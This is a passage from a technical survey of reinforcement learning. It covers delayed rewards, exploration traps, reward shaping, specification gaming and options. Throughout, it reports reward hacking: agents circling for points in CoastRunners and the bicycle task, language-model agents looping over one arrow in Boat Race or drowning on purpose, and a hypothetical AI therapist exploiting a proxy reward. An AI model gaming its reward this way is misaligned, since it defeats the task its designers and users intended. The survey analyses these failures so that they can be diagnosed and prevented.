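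Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, tested exploration on a chain of N states. The agent starts next to the left end, which gives a reward of 0.001 per step, while the right end gives 1. An episode lasts N + 9 steps, so the best policy earns 10 points. In a chain of 30 states, staying at the left end earns about 0.04. Even so, an agent that explores one random action at a time needs, on average, at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes to learn the best policy. This minimum is 611 episodes for 20 states and about 524,000 for 30.

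Their own agent, bootstrapped DQN, learns several value estimates in parallel, picks one at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. One optimistic estimate can therefore keep it heading right for a whole episode. It succeeded on long chains where the other agents failed, although *Provable and Practical* (2023) later found that its performance also dropped quickly as the chain grew. Across 49 Atari games, it reached human scores about 30% faster than DQN, but its best scores were similar to DQN's.

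Osband and colleagues suggest that simple random exploration works well in many Atari games because the small rewards there always lead toward a good policy. They add that such exploration would be hopeless if the agent received a small reward for dying. Kangaroo falls between these two cases, because the points for punching do not lead the agent up the ladder.

A small penalty along the way can do the same damage as a small reward elsewhere. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents had to find a hidden path and lost 1/128 of a point for each step off it. The best policy never leaves the path, so the penalty does not change which policy is best. Yet the success rate fell to zero for every type of network. The agents spent all 128 steps of each episode wandering among places they had already found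 to be safe. Novelty bonuses brought the success rate back up to 55% to 60% for two of the network types. The same penalty did not have this effect in a second task, which had no safe place to wait.

### Why unpaid steps get no learning signal

Suppose the kangaroo steps towards a ladder. The step earns nothing, and if the agent has never gained anything from the new position, it values that position at zero too. The update compares zero with zero, so it changes nothing. If the step also takes the kangaroo away from a monkey, the step's estimated value can fall, because the kangaroo's next punch is further off.

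Even after the agent reaches the goal, it learns the value of its early moves slowly. In the simplest form of Q-learning, the reward's effect moves back one step each time the agent completes the route. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.95, a 10-point reward at the end of an eight-step route first affects the estimated value of the opening move on the eighth success, adding only about 0.0005 points. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove that the number of updates this kind of learning needs to correct its estimates grows exponentially with the reward's delay. Agents can shorten the process by replaying old experience or learning from several steps at a time.

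The alternative is to wait until the episode ends and credit each action with everything that followed it. The first action then gets credit for the reward immediately, but its credit also depends on every later decision and accident. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) notes that spreading a final reward over all steps reinforces useless actions in successful episodes and discourages useful ones in failed episodes. For example, an agent that climbs two floors well and dies on the third would learn to avoid climbing.

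A learned value estimate can help, but it tends to be weakest for actions far from the final reward, where the agent needs it most. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) found that such an estimate can predict total reward well and still rank individual actions unreliably, especially these distant ones.

### Zero-incentive dynamics

*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) formally describes essential steps that earn no reward. It treats a task as a graph in which each state is a point and each possible move is an arrow. A bottleneck is a smallest set of arrows whose removal would cut every route from the starting states to the goal. A bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics if none of its arrows gives more than the ordinary reward for a move, which is usually zero.

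This problem differs from having few rewards, because a task can become harder even as its rewards become denser. In a small maze, Molinghen and Lenaerts removed up to four unrewarded moves, which raised the share of moves that earn a reward from 3.0% to 3.1%. An agent moving at random then reached the exit less often.

The main tests use the Laser Learning Environment, a grid in which several agents have to reach exits on the far side of coloured lasers. An agent can block a beam of its own colour by standing in it, which lets the others pass, but a beam of another colour kills it. Agents earn 1 point for collecting a gem or reaching an exit and lose 1 for dying, which ends the episode. They get no reward for getting past a laser, although they have to do so to reach the exits.

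Molinghen and Lenaerts trained five algorithms on a map with four agents and three lasers, for 4 million steps with 16 runs each. Two of the algorithms, HAVEN and MASER, choose subgoals for the agents, and neither did better than VDN, a simpler method that adds up one value estimate per agent. When the researchers rewarded the agents for crossing lasers, all five algorithms solved the map. Molinghen and Lenaerts suggest that HAVEN and MASER need rewards near a subgoal to find it, since both rely on estimates of future reward.

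They then varied the delay on a smaller map with two lasers, where agents received a reward 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 steps after first crossing each laser. They ran each version 30 times and chose the rewards so that the best policy stayed the same. The agents learned fastest when the reward came immediately, and the resulting policy got steadily worse as the delay grew. Without any reward for crossing, they learned much more slowly than with an immediate one.

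A four-step delay reduces a reward by only 19% at a discount factor of 0.95, which Molinghen and Lenaerts used on the larger map. Most of the harm therefore probably comes from the difficulty of linking the reward to the crossing, even though the agents could see a counter showing how long ago they had crossed. The experiment covers one algorithm on one small map, so we can't infer from it how much delay a stronger agent could tolerate.

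### Games designed to mislead

In *Deceptive Games*, Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) designed small arcade games in which following the rewards leads away from the best policy. In one type, which they call a greed trap, a small early reward leads the player to take an action that puts a larger one out of reach. They tested 36 planning agents, which use a model of the game to simulate future moves, ten times each on every level.

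Many agents fell into the traps even though they had the rules. In SisterSaviour, killing a hostage earns 2 points and rescuing one earns 1, but only a player who rescues all three can defeat the enemy and earn 14 more. Just 14 of 360 runs did so. The agents did better in DeceptiCoins, Flower and Invest, where about a third of the runs on each game's first level met the designers' standard for sensible play.

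Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *Superstition" in the Network*, tested a learning agent on versions of these games. They used A2C, an algorithm that adjusts its policy directly and also learns a value estimate. They trained five A2C agents per game for 5 million frames each and compared them with six planning algorithms that had 40 milliseconds to choose each move. Each algorithm played each game about 150 times, with these average scores:

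| Algorithm | DeceptiCoins 1 | DeceptiCoins 2 | DeceptiCoins 3 | Flower | Invest | WaferThinMints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C (learning) | 5.0 | 3.79 | 2.0 | 228.86 | 69.6 | −6.21 |
| A* | 3.36 | 3.54 | 1.33 | 604.99 | 17.53 | 1.92 |
| Greedy search | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.23 | 6.83 | 1.0 | −5.15 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.99 | 392.73 | 3.5 | 5.73 |
| NovelTS | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 298.51 | 4.8 | 8.75 |
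| Return42 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 329.73 | 190.12 | −2.66 |
| YBCriber | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 300.73 | 10.91 | 5.2 |

**DeceptiCoins** offers two paths to the exit, one with a few coins close to the start and the other with more coins further away. Once the player enters a path, it cannot go back. The three levels present this choice on increasingly large maps. A2C found the better path on the smallest map, took several times longer to learn it on the second, and settled for the near coins on the third. Because the choice itself stayed the same, the extra distance alone was enough to make A2C fail.

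In **Flower**, the player can score more by waiting. A seed is worth nothing, but it grows in stages into a flower worth 10 points. After the player picks it and moves away, a new seed starts growing. A2C's score rose at first, then dropped as training continued. The agent had found a circuit through all the flowers and kept getting faster at it, until the flowers no longer had time to grow.

Collecting flowers faster can lower an agent's score. Suppose a flower is worth nothing for its first 9 steps, 4 points from step 10 and 10 points from step 20. An agent that returns every 20 steps earns 0.5 points per step from each flower. One that returns every 10 steps earns 0.4, and one that returns every 9 steps earns nothing. Early in training the agent is slow, so it usually finds grown flowers and learns that reaching a flower quickly is good. Each small gain in speed then seems to be an improvement,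 because the lost points show up only on later rounds. To recover, the agent would have to slow down for a whole circuit, and a single random pause rarely shows any benefit. Bontrager and colleagues note that some of the planners may have scored higher simply because they were worse at collecting flowers.

**Invest** makes the player pay first. After collecting a few coins, the player can give points to three bankers, who return a larger sum later:

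- the green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps
- the red banker turns 7 into 15 after 60
- the blue banker turns 5 into 10 after 90

The best strategy is to invest with all three bankers as often as possible. At first, the A2C agents invested by accident and scored fairly well. They then learned to avoid the immediate losses, dropping the blue banker first, then the red and finally the green. Later they returned to the green banker alone. All five agents learned the same routine of paying the green banker, running to a far corner and waiting there for the money. The run took about as long as the repayment, so the agents apparently came to associate the corner with the reward. Bontrager and colleagues compare this to superstition. The routine lowered their scores, because the agents had to walk back before they could invest again.

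Discounting explains part of this result. At γ = 0.99, the blue investment is worth −5 + 10 × 0.99⁹⁰, or about −0.95, so an agent with that discount factor is right to refuse it. The red one is worth about +1.2, more than the green one's +0.7, so ignoring it is a mistake.

WaferThinMints tests whether an agent can stop doing what has worked so far. The first nine mints earn a point each, but the tenth kills the player and subtracts 20 points. A2C had the lowest score, though its training had not fully converged.

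These games show that the failures can happen, and the replays make the causes unusually easy to see, but neither shows how common such traps are in games not designed to be deceptive. DeceptiCoins also differs from a reward loop, since a kangaroo that punches monkeys can still go to the ladder afterwards. The comparison between learners and planners is loose because the planners had an exact model of the game but very little time, while A2C had no model and millions of frames of practice. Bontrager and colleagues used default settings for one algorithm and expected that newer methods might solve the games.

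### Delayed and misleading rewards with newer agents

Standard algorithms still fail when rewards are long delayed. In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) used Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials to make tools, and withheld all the rewards for tools and materials until the end of the episode. PPO then performed about as badly as random play, whether episodes lasted 150 steps or 1,000. It had no earlier rewards to distract it, so the delay alone was enough to cause the failure.

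Their remedy uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to read each finished episode and pick out the earlier events that led to the reward. The system moves the reward to those events without changing the total. The agent learned far more than PPO, and at 1,000 steps it scored about twice as high as LaRe, an earlier method that also uses a language model. This suggests PPO was already taking useful actions by chance but failing to learn from them. Moving rewards earlier also weakens the effect of discounting, which may explain some of the gain.

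Better credit assignment cannot help if the agent never tries the right behaviour. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to play small grid games presented as text. In one game, Boat Race, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles but is supposed to complete laps. The trained models stepped back and forth over a single arrow, earned about 22 points and never tried a lap.

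Çağatan and Zhao call this a failure of exploration and put the highest possible score at about 50. Their own results give reason to doubt that. A larger model with no training on the game completed laps but earned only 24 points. They also estimated the maximum from an earlier version of the benchmark while limiting episodes to 50 steps. The loop therefore seems to earn almost as many points as the laps, which makes the reward itself a large part of the problem.

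Island Navigation, another of their games, is a clearer case because its reward matches the intended task. The agent loses a point with each step, and the episode ends when it enters either the goal or the water. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. An agent that drowns quickly loses fewer points than one that wanders for a long time, so the smaller models learned to head for the water.

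Comparing actions step by step did not change this. A low entropy bonus had no effect, and a high one made the models' output incoherent. One run of the largest trained model did learn to reach the goal, scoring about 45. Four much stronger models, including GPT-5-mini, scored between 43.7 and 46.0 without training on the game, so they did not need to discover the route by trial and error.

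## When the reward itself is wrong: payments for progress and specification gaming

In Island Navigation the reward matched the intended task, so the failure came from learning. In other tasks a loop earns more reward than the intended behaviour, and an agent that learns well will choose the loop. Designers often create this problem by rewarding steps towards a goal. These rewards speed up learning, but an agent that can repeat a rewarded step may have no reason to reach the goal.

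### The boat race and the bicycle

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, the player is meant to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than is possible by completing the course normally.

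OpenAI had put the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect progress in the race. That was probably a fair assumption about people, who hit targets on their way to the finish. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as reward shaping, which means adding rewards for progress to speed up learning. OpenAI didn't add these points, which came with the game, but they had the same effect as added rewards.

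In the other classic case, researchers did add the reward themselves. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent trained to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The original passage, as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, places these circles around the starting point, though some later accounts place them around the goal. When the goal is far away, half of every circle brings the bicycle closer to it. If the reward is proportional to progress, a lap with a radius of 20 metres earns the reward for 40 metres of progress, with no penalty for the 40 metres of retreat.

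Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal just past the last one. Each move between positions costs 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. Suppose the designer adds a 3-point bonus for each of these moves towards the goal. A move forward then earns 2 points and a move back still costs 1, so a round trip earns 1 point. Without discounting, the agent always gains by making one more round trip before it finishes, so it never finishes.

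Discounting can prevent this looping. At γ = 0.99, riding straight to the goal is worth about 103 points, compared with about 51 for endless round trips from the first position. The loop is better only when γ is above about 0.995. Because reaching the goal ends the episode, this is another case where a higher γ makes the agent more likely to choose the loop.

A smaller bonus would also work here. The agent loses 2 points in moves on each round trip, so any bonus below 2 makes the trip a net loss. In a larger task, though, the designer would have to know how many points the agent loses on every loop it might find. In another set of lecture slides, *Shaping*, Parr (2024) calls this balancing tricky in practice and gives the example of a robot footballer rewarded for reaching the ball. The robot can earn more by touching the ball over and over than by trying to score.

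### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward misspecification is a fault in the reward, while specification gaming (also called reward hacking) is behaviour that scores well on the stated reward without accomplishing the intended task. Goodhart's law is the broader observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide to what people want once they start optimising it. Researchers trace it to Charles Goodhart's 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom.

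*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In one, the agent is rewarded for the wrong thing, and the designer has to change the reward. In the other, the reward is reasonable but the agent gets around the challenge through a bug or a missing rule in the environment, which the designer has to fix. The boat race shows why the boundary is unclear, because a designer could end the loop either by no longer rewarding targets the boat has already hit or by stopping the targets from reappearing.

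The proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, can look sound for much of training. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe experiments in which the proxy reward and the true reward rose together at first, but then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. They also point out that in some recorded cases of hacking, the agent's policy is not the best one even under the proxy.

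### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its expected return under another. The two reward functions are hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy scores better on the proxy but worse on the true reward. Otherwise, it is unhackable.

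The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is 1 point for each clean room. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, no choice of rooms can score higher than another under the proxy but lower under the true reward. If the proxy gives points only for the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the attic is worth 1 point and the other two are worth 2.

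A proxy that ignores differences in value can be harmless or harmful, depending on how large the differences are. A proxy that pays 1 point for every room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. If the kitchen is worth 3 points, the same proxy still ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although together they are worth only 2.5.

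These proxies are safe only because the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it could choose at random whether to clean, the proxy that ignores the kitchen could give a worse robot a higher score. A robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, averages 0.5 points under both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time averages 0.4 points under the proxy but 1.4 under the true reward.

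Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same expected return. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and a random policy can shift these frequencies slightly in any direction the environment allows. Outside these two cases, some shift will raise one return and lower the other. The result still holds if the agent is limited to policies that come close to the maximum proxy reward. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither matches the true ranking nor gives every policy the same expected return.

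Skalse and colleagues say this standard is arguably too strict. A tiny disagreement about two poor policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never produce either. They stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking, and cite an experimental study in which optimising a proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. A reward loop needs a much larger disagreement, in which the proxy ranks the loop above the behaviour the designer wants.

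### Payments that cancel around a loop

Designers can pay for progress without changing the ranking of policies. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how. The designer gives every state s a number, Φ(s), called its potential, which might be an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the task's reward plus

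$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A move to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and a move back costs about as much. The discounted sum of these payments over T steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

Suppose an agent moves from the ground to a ladder, then to a landing, and then drops back to the ground. The potentials are 0 for the ground, 4 for the ladder and 10 for the landing. The table compares rewarding only upward moves with potential-based shaping.

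| Move | Upward moves only, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground to ladder | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Ladder to landing | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Landing to ground | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Discounted total for one lap | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.9, the total is 3.6 + 0.9 × 5 − 0.81 × 10, which is 0. If the ground had a potential other than 0, a single lap would not cancel exactly at γ = 0.9. But over an endless future, the payments would add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent did, because γᵀ approaches 0 as T grows. Every policy that starts from the same state gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

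The proof for action values takes one step. The best action values, Q*, satisfy the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the added payments, so the new action values are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Subtracting the same number from the value of every action in a state doesn't change which action is best. Klassen notes that the identity holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

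In the bicycle example, Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move still earns 2 points, but a move back now loses 4. The round trip loses 2 points, as it did before anyone added a bonus.

The method also suits composite objectives. Ng and colleagues used a grid in which the agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. Klassen gives their potential as

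$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t$$

where n is the number of flags the agent has collected and t estimates how many steps it takes to reach the goal directly. If t is 40, the potential rises from −36 to −28 with the first flag, and each flag earns 8 points without discounting. The agent can't earn the payment twice because the state records which flags it has. A boat race would need a similar record. A potential based only on position returns to its starting value after each lap, so it couldn't reward completing one unless the state also counted laps.

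Direct shaping gives the agent the value of Φ as a reward at every step, while potential-based shaping rewards improvements in Φ, as *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* explains in its comparison of the two methods on robot locomotion. On the landing in the example above, direct shaping would give the agent 10 points for every step it stood still.

### Where the guarantee stops

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change is safe in every task. If the added payments around a loop total more than zero, there is some task in which the agent does best to stay in that loop. They may still be harmless in a task where the loop is long or dangerous. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this work by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task. The question of whether payments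 around a loop total more than zero also applies to novelty bonuses and to rewards for each step of a language model's reasoning.

Without discounting, the theorem needs two further conditions. Every policy must eventually reach a final state that it can't leave and that gives no more reward, and the identity above requires that state to have a potential of zero. How an episode ends also matters with discounting. If an agent climbs to the landing and dies there, it has collected 3.6 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.1 points for its progress. The software has to treat the potential after death as zero, so that the last step cancels those 8.1 points. Otherwise, the agent earns more by dying on the landing than by dying on the ground. Many Atari experiments end an episode whenever the agent loses a life, so this mistake would often affect them.

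Small departures from the formula can make the loop rewarding again. Parr mentions that people sometimes leave out the discount and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). For an agent with γ = 0.9, one lap from the ground is then worth 4 + 0.9 × 6 − 0.81 × 10, or 1.3 points. Reward clipping has a similar effect. If the training software clips the rewards of 3.6, 5 and −10 to 1, 1 and −1, the lap is worth about 1.1 points, because the clipped penalty for going back is too small to cancel the bonuses.

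Even with a correct shaping formula, the agent may learn slowly. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra reward but starts with its action values raised by the potential Φ. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at those values. A bad guess wastes exploration, though Parr points out that the best policy remains the same. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, but a designer who already knew those values would have little need to train the agent.

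Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy even when that policy is a loop, which is its most important limit. In CoastRunners, circling the lagoon would still score higher than finishing the race if the designer added a potential for progress along the course. The designer would have to replace the points for targets with a reward for finishing, and could then use a potential to help the agent find the finish.

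### Treating a means as an end

Many rewards for progress come from a sensible judgement that a state is valuable for what can follow it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study what happens when a designer writes that judgement into the reward in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025). They call a state that is useful for reaching something else an instrumental goal, and a state that people want for its own sake a terminal goal.

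Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

- The common state has a reward of 0. When the agent chooses to move, it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise remains where it is.
- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move to the terminal goal.
- The terminal goal has a large reward, M. The agent then returns to the common state.

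The designer wants the highest average reward per step. The best policy always moves, and it earns

$$r_* = \frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}$$

If ε is 0.01 and M is 100, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Under the worst policy, the agent goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

Now suppose the proxy gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5 instead of −1. Staying there earns 5 proxy points per step, while the full cycle earns 105 points in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays at the instrumental goal and gets the worst possible true reward. The terminal goal is still worth twenty times as much in the proxy, but the agent can collect it only once every 102 steps.

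Marklund and colleagues define the mistake precisely. Let r be the true reward and V* the value of each state, meaning the reward an agent can expect from there under the best policy, over and above the long-run average. A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, for some positive number c and some constant k,

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

The degree β is greater than 0 and at most 1. The constants c and k are there because rescaling a reward or adding the same amount to every state doesn't change which policy has the highest average. At β = 1, the proxy rewards only value. The next table shows the case ε = 0.01, M = 100 and β = 0.05, with values measured relative to the common state.

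| State | True reward | Value | Proxy with 5% conflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

The instrumental goal has almost the same value as the terminal goal because it is only one step away. Mixing in 5% of that value turns a reward of −1 into a reward of 3.9. Staying then earns 3.9 proxy points per step, while the full cycle earns about 1.0, so the agent stays. In this example, the agent does the same at any degree of conflation above about 2%.

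Their main theorem shows that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With 5% conflation, the proof uses an ε below about 0.017 and an M above 3,600, which are stricter bounds than the example needs. Because the theorem's choice of environment depends on the degree of conflation, a small enough amount can still be harmless in a fixed environment, as conflation below 2% is in this example.

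Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to this mistake. Some states have high reward but can't be visited often, and others have high value and can be visited often, but their own reward is well below average. Their example is a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. A cured patient leaves, so the therapist can't collect the reward for that cure again. But it can keep persuading the patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, a useful early step, without ever extending the exercise.

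The theorem applies only to the three-state example, and the researchers leave a more general one to future work. They also expect their definition to be too narrow for real settings, where a flawed reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

### Learned rewards in Atari

A designer can make this mistake without writing a reward by hand. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a network learns a reward function that explains their choices. The method assumes that people judge each clip by the rewards within it. But someone may prefer a clip because they expect the agent to succeed soon after it ends.

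Marklund and colleagues analyse a person who judges clips this way and has accurate beliefs about the future. If the clips each show a single step from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant. This complete conflation leads to the worst outcome in the three-state example with ε = 0.01 whenever M is above about 1.01. Longer clips include more of the true reward, so the network learns a mixture of reward and value.

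Marklund and colleagues see this pattern in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents on learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent had to use a ladder on its way to the key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. In Marklund and colleagues' reading, the agent received learned reward for being on the rung because good outcomes usually follow from that position. The example has both properties they describe, because the agent could stay on the rung without limit, while completing the level ended the game.

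In another game, Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped and missed. Catching the suspect would have earned points in the game, but the agent collected learned reward without doing so. Marklund and colleagues suggest that nearly catching the suspect also earned learned reward, and they treat this as a separate error from confusing value with reward.

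In their Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they stopped collecting new human feedback. When people kept comparing clips during training, they could see the agent's new behaviour and correct the reward. OpenAI had similarly suggested that a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling in the boat race. Marklund and colleagues are less optimistic about fixing each loop as it appears, because an agent that leaves one instrumental goal may settle at another. The Atari result shows that repeated correction can work, at least where people can watch the behaviour and recognise the loop.

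### Paying for good choices instead of good positions

A reward can contain information about future success without creating a loop. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, study a reward based on the optimal advantage, which compares an action with the best one available:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. If the agent receives this advantage, A*, as its reward, the highest return it can get from any state is 0, and it gets that only by choosing a best action every time. The best policies are therefore the same as under the original reward. The discount factor also no longer affects which policies are best, because the highest possible future return is always 0.

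The three-state example shows how rewarding an agent according to A* differs from rewarding it according to V*. By staying at the instrumental goal, the agent loses 1 point and gives up the 0.97 points per step it could earn elsewhere, so staying has an advantage of about −1.97. Moving on has an advantage of 0. An agent rewarded according to A* therefore leaves at once, whereas one rewarded according to V* stays.

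Advantage is also a case of potential-based shaping. Knox and colleagues show that using V* as the potential turns the original reward into A*. Rewarding the agent for changes in the value of its position removes the loop created by rewarding it for the value itself.

This protection depends on accurate advantages. A network that learns them from human choices will make errors, and in some states it may estimate the best action's advantage as slightly above 0. If the errors around a loop add up to +0.1, an undiscounted agent can collect 0.1 points per lap indefinitely. Knox and colleagues found that the harm depends on the largest total reward around any loop in the environment. They recommend choosing the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, without adding the advantages up over time. A small error can still cause a poor choice in one state, but a positive total around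 a loop no longer gives the agent a reason to repeat it.

### Three tests that separate the faults

A researcher who has an example of the intended behaviour can use three tests to tell whether the problem is a faulty reward, a distorting training setup or a failure to find the better policy. The example can come from a human player, a written script or another agent trained with extra help.

To check whether the reward is misspecified, a researcher can play the loop and the intended behaviour for the same length of game and compare their undiscounted scores, including whatever each policy earns after it reaches the goal. If the intended behaviour scores more, the loop isn't the best policy under the stated reward. If the loop scores more, the reward is probably misspecified, though a more skilful version of the intended behaviour might still win. OpenAI could be confident that the CoastRunners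 reward was misspecified because the loop beat any score a boat can get by completing the course normally. The conclusion is less certain for the text version of Boat Race that Çağatan and Zhao used, since completing laps earned barely more than stepping back and forth.

**The researcher then compares them again under the objective the agent trains on.** The researcher takes the rewards from the same games, clips them as the training software does, and discounts them at the agent's γ. The calculation also has to use the same interval between decisions and the same rule for ending an episode. In the earlier example of a loop and a repeatable 100-point goal, the goal earns more in the game but is worth only about 5.2 at γ = 0.99, against 9.5 for the loop. Clipping reduces the goal's value further, to about 0.05. Applying clipping and discounting separately shows which of them the researcher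 needs to change.

If reaching the goal ends the episode, looping can score higher than finishing the task. Discounting can also favour finishing in such a case, so an agent that finishes the task could start looping after someone raises its discount factor.

**The researcher can start training from the intended behaviour**, using a policy that already reaches the goal and keeping the usual reward and settings. If the agent keeps this behaviour, and the behaviour wins both comparisons, the original agent probably failed to find it. If the agent drifts into the loop, the training objective may favour the loop.

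| Fault | Higher score in the game | Higher value in training | After starting from the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified reward | Loop | Loop | Agent returns to the loop |
| Distorting training setup | Intended behaviour | Loop | Agent returns to the loop |
| Failure to find the better policy | Intended behaviour | Intended behaviour | Agent keeps the intended behaviour |

The last test should work as follows in Jueng's grid. If pits are worth 5 points, an agent that starts with correct action values would keep walking to the goal, because each accidental fall would confirm that a pit is worth less than the goal. If pits are worth 20 points, an agent that starts on the route to the goal but knows nothing about the pits would abandon the route after a few falls raised its estimate of a pit's value.

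The result is harder to interpret with a neural network. If the researcher copies a good policy but leaves the value estimates untrained, the first updates can destroy the policy for reasons unrelated to the reward. Training the value estimates first, while holding the policy fixed, can avoid this. An agent may also keep the intended behaviour only because it explores too little to discover the loop. To check for that, the researcher can start a second set of runs from the loop with the same settings. If each agent keeps the behaviour it started with, the learning process is getting stuck in both places, and only the comparison under the training objective shows which behaviour scores higher.

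## How subgoals and options can lead an agent to a distant goal

When an agent fails to find a better policy, its designer can divide the task into shorter parts without changing the task's reward. In Kangaroo, reaching the next ladder is much easier to learn than rescuing the joey. An agent that can already reach and climb any ladder needs to make only a few more decisions to get to the top. Researchers can describe such parts precisely as options.

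### What an option is

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option as a combination of three parts, ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- the initiation set, I, contains the states in which the agent may start the option
- the policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs
- the termination rule, β, gives the probability that the option ends in each state

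A ladder-climbing option in Kangaroo could start whenever the kangaroo is at the foot of a ladder. Its policy would mostly choose the up action, and the option would end when she reaches the next floor or loses a life. A designer can also add a time limit so that the agent doesn't stay in an option that isn't making progress.

A single action is also an option that always ends after one step, so an agent can choose from a set that includes both long skills and single actions. It normally follows the chosen option's policy until the option ends, then chooses again.

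### Why options don't change what the agent prefers

Suppose the agent starts option o in state s at time t, and the option ends k steps later. If the agent makes the best available choices from then on, the option's value is

$$Q^*(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}R_{t+k} + \gamma^{k}\max_{o'}Q^*(S_{t+k},o')\Big]$$

The first terms are the rewards the agent collects during the option, with the usual discount for each step. The last term is the value of the best next option, discounted for all k steps. An agent can learn these values with a form of Q-learning that updates once each time an option ends.

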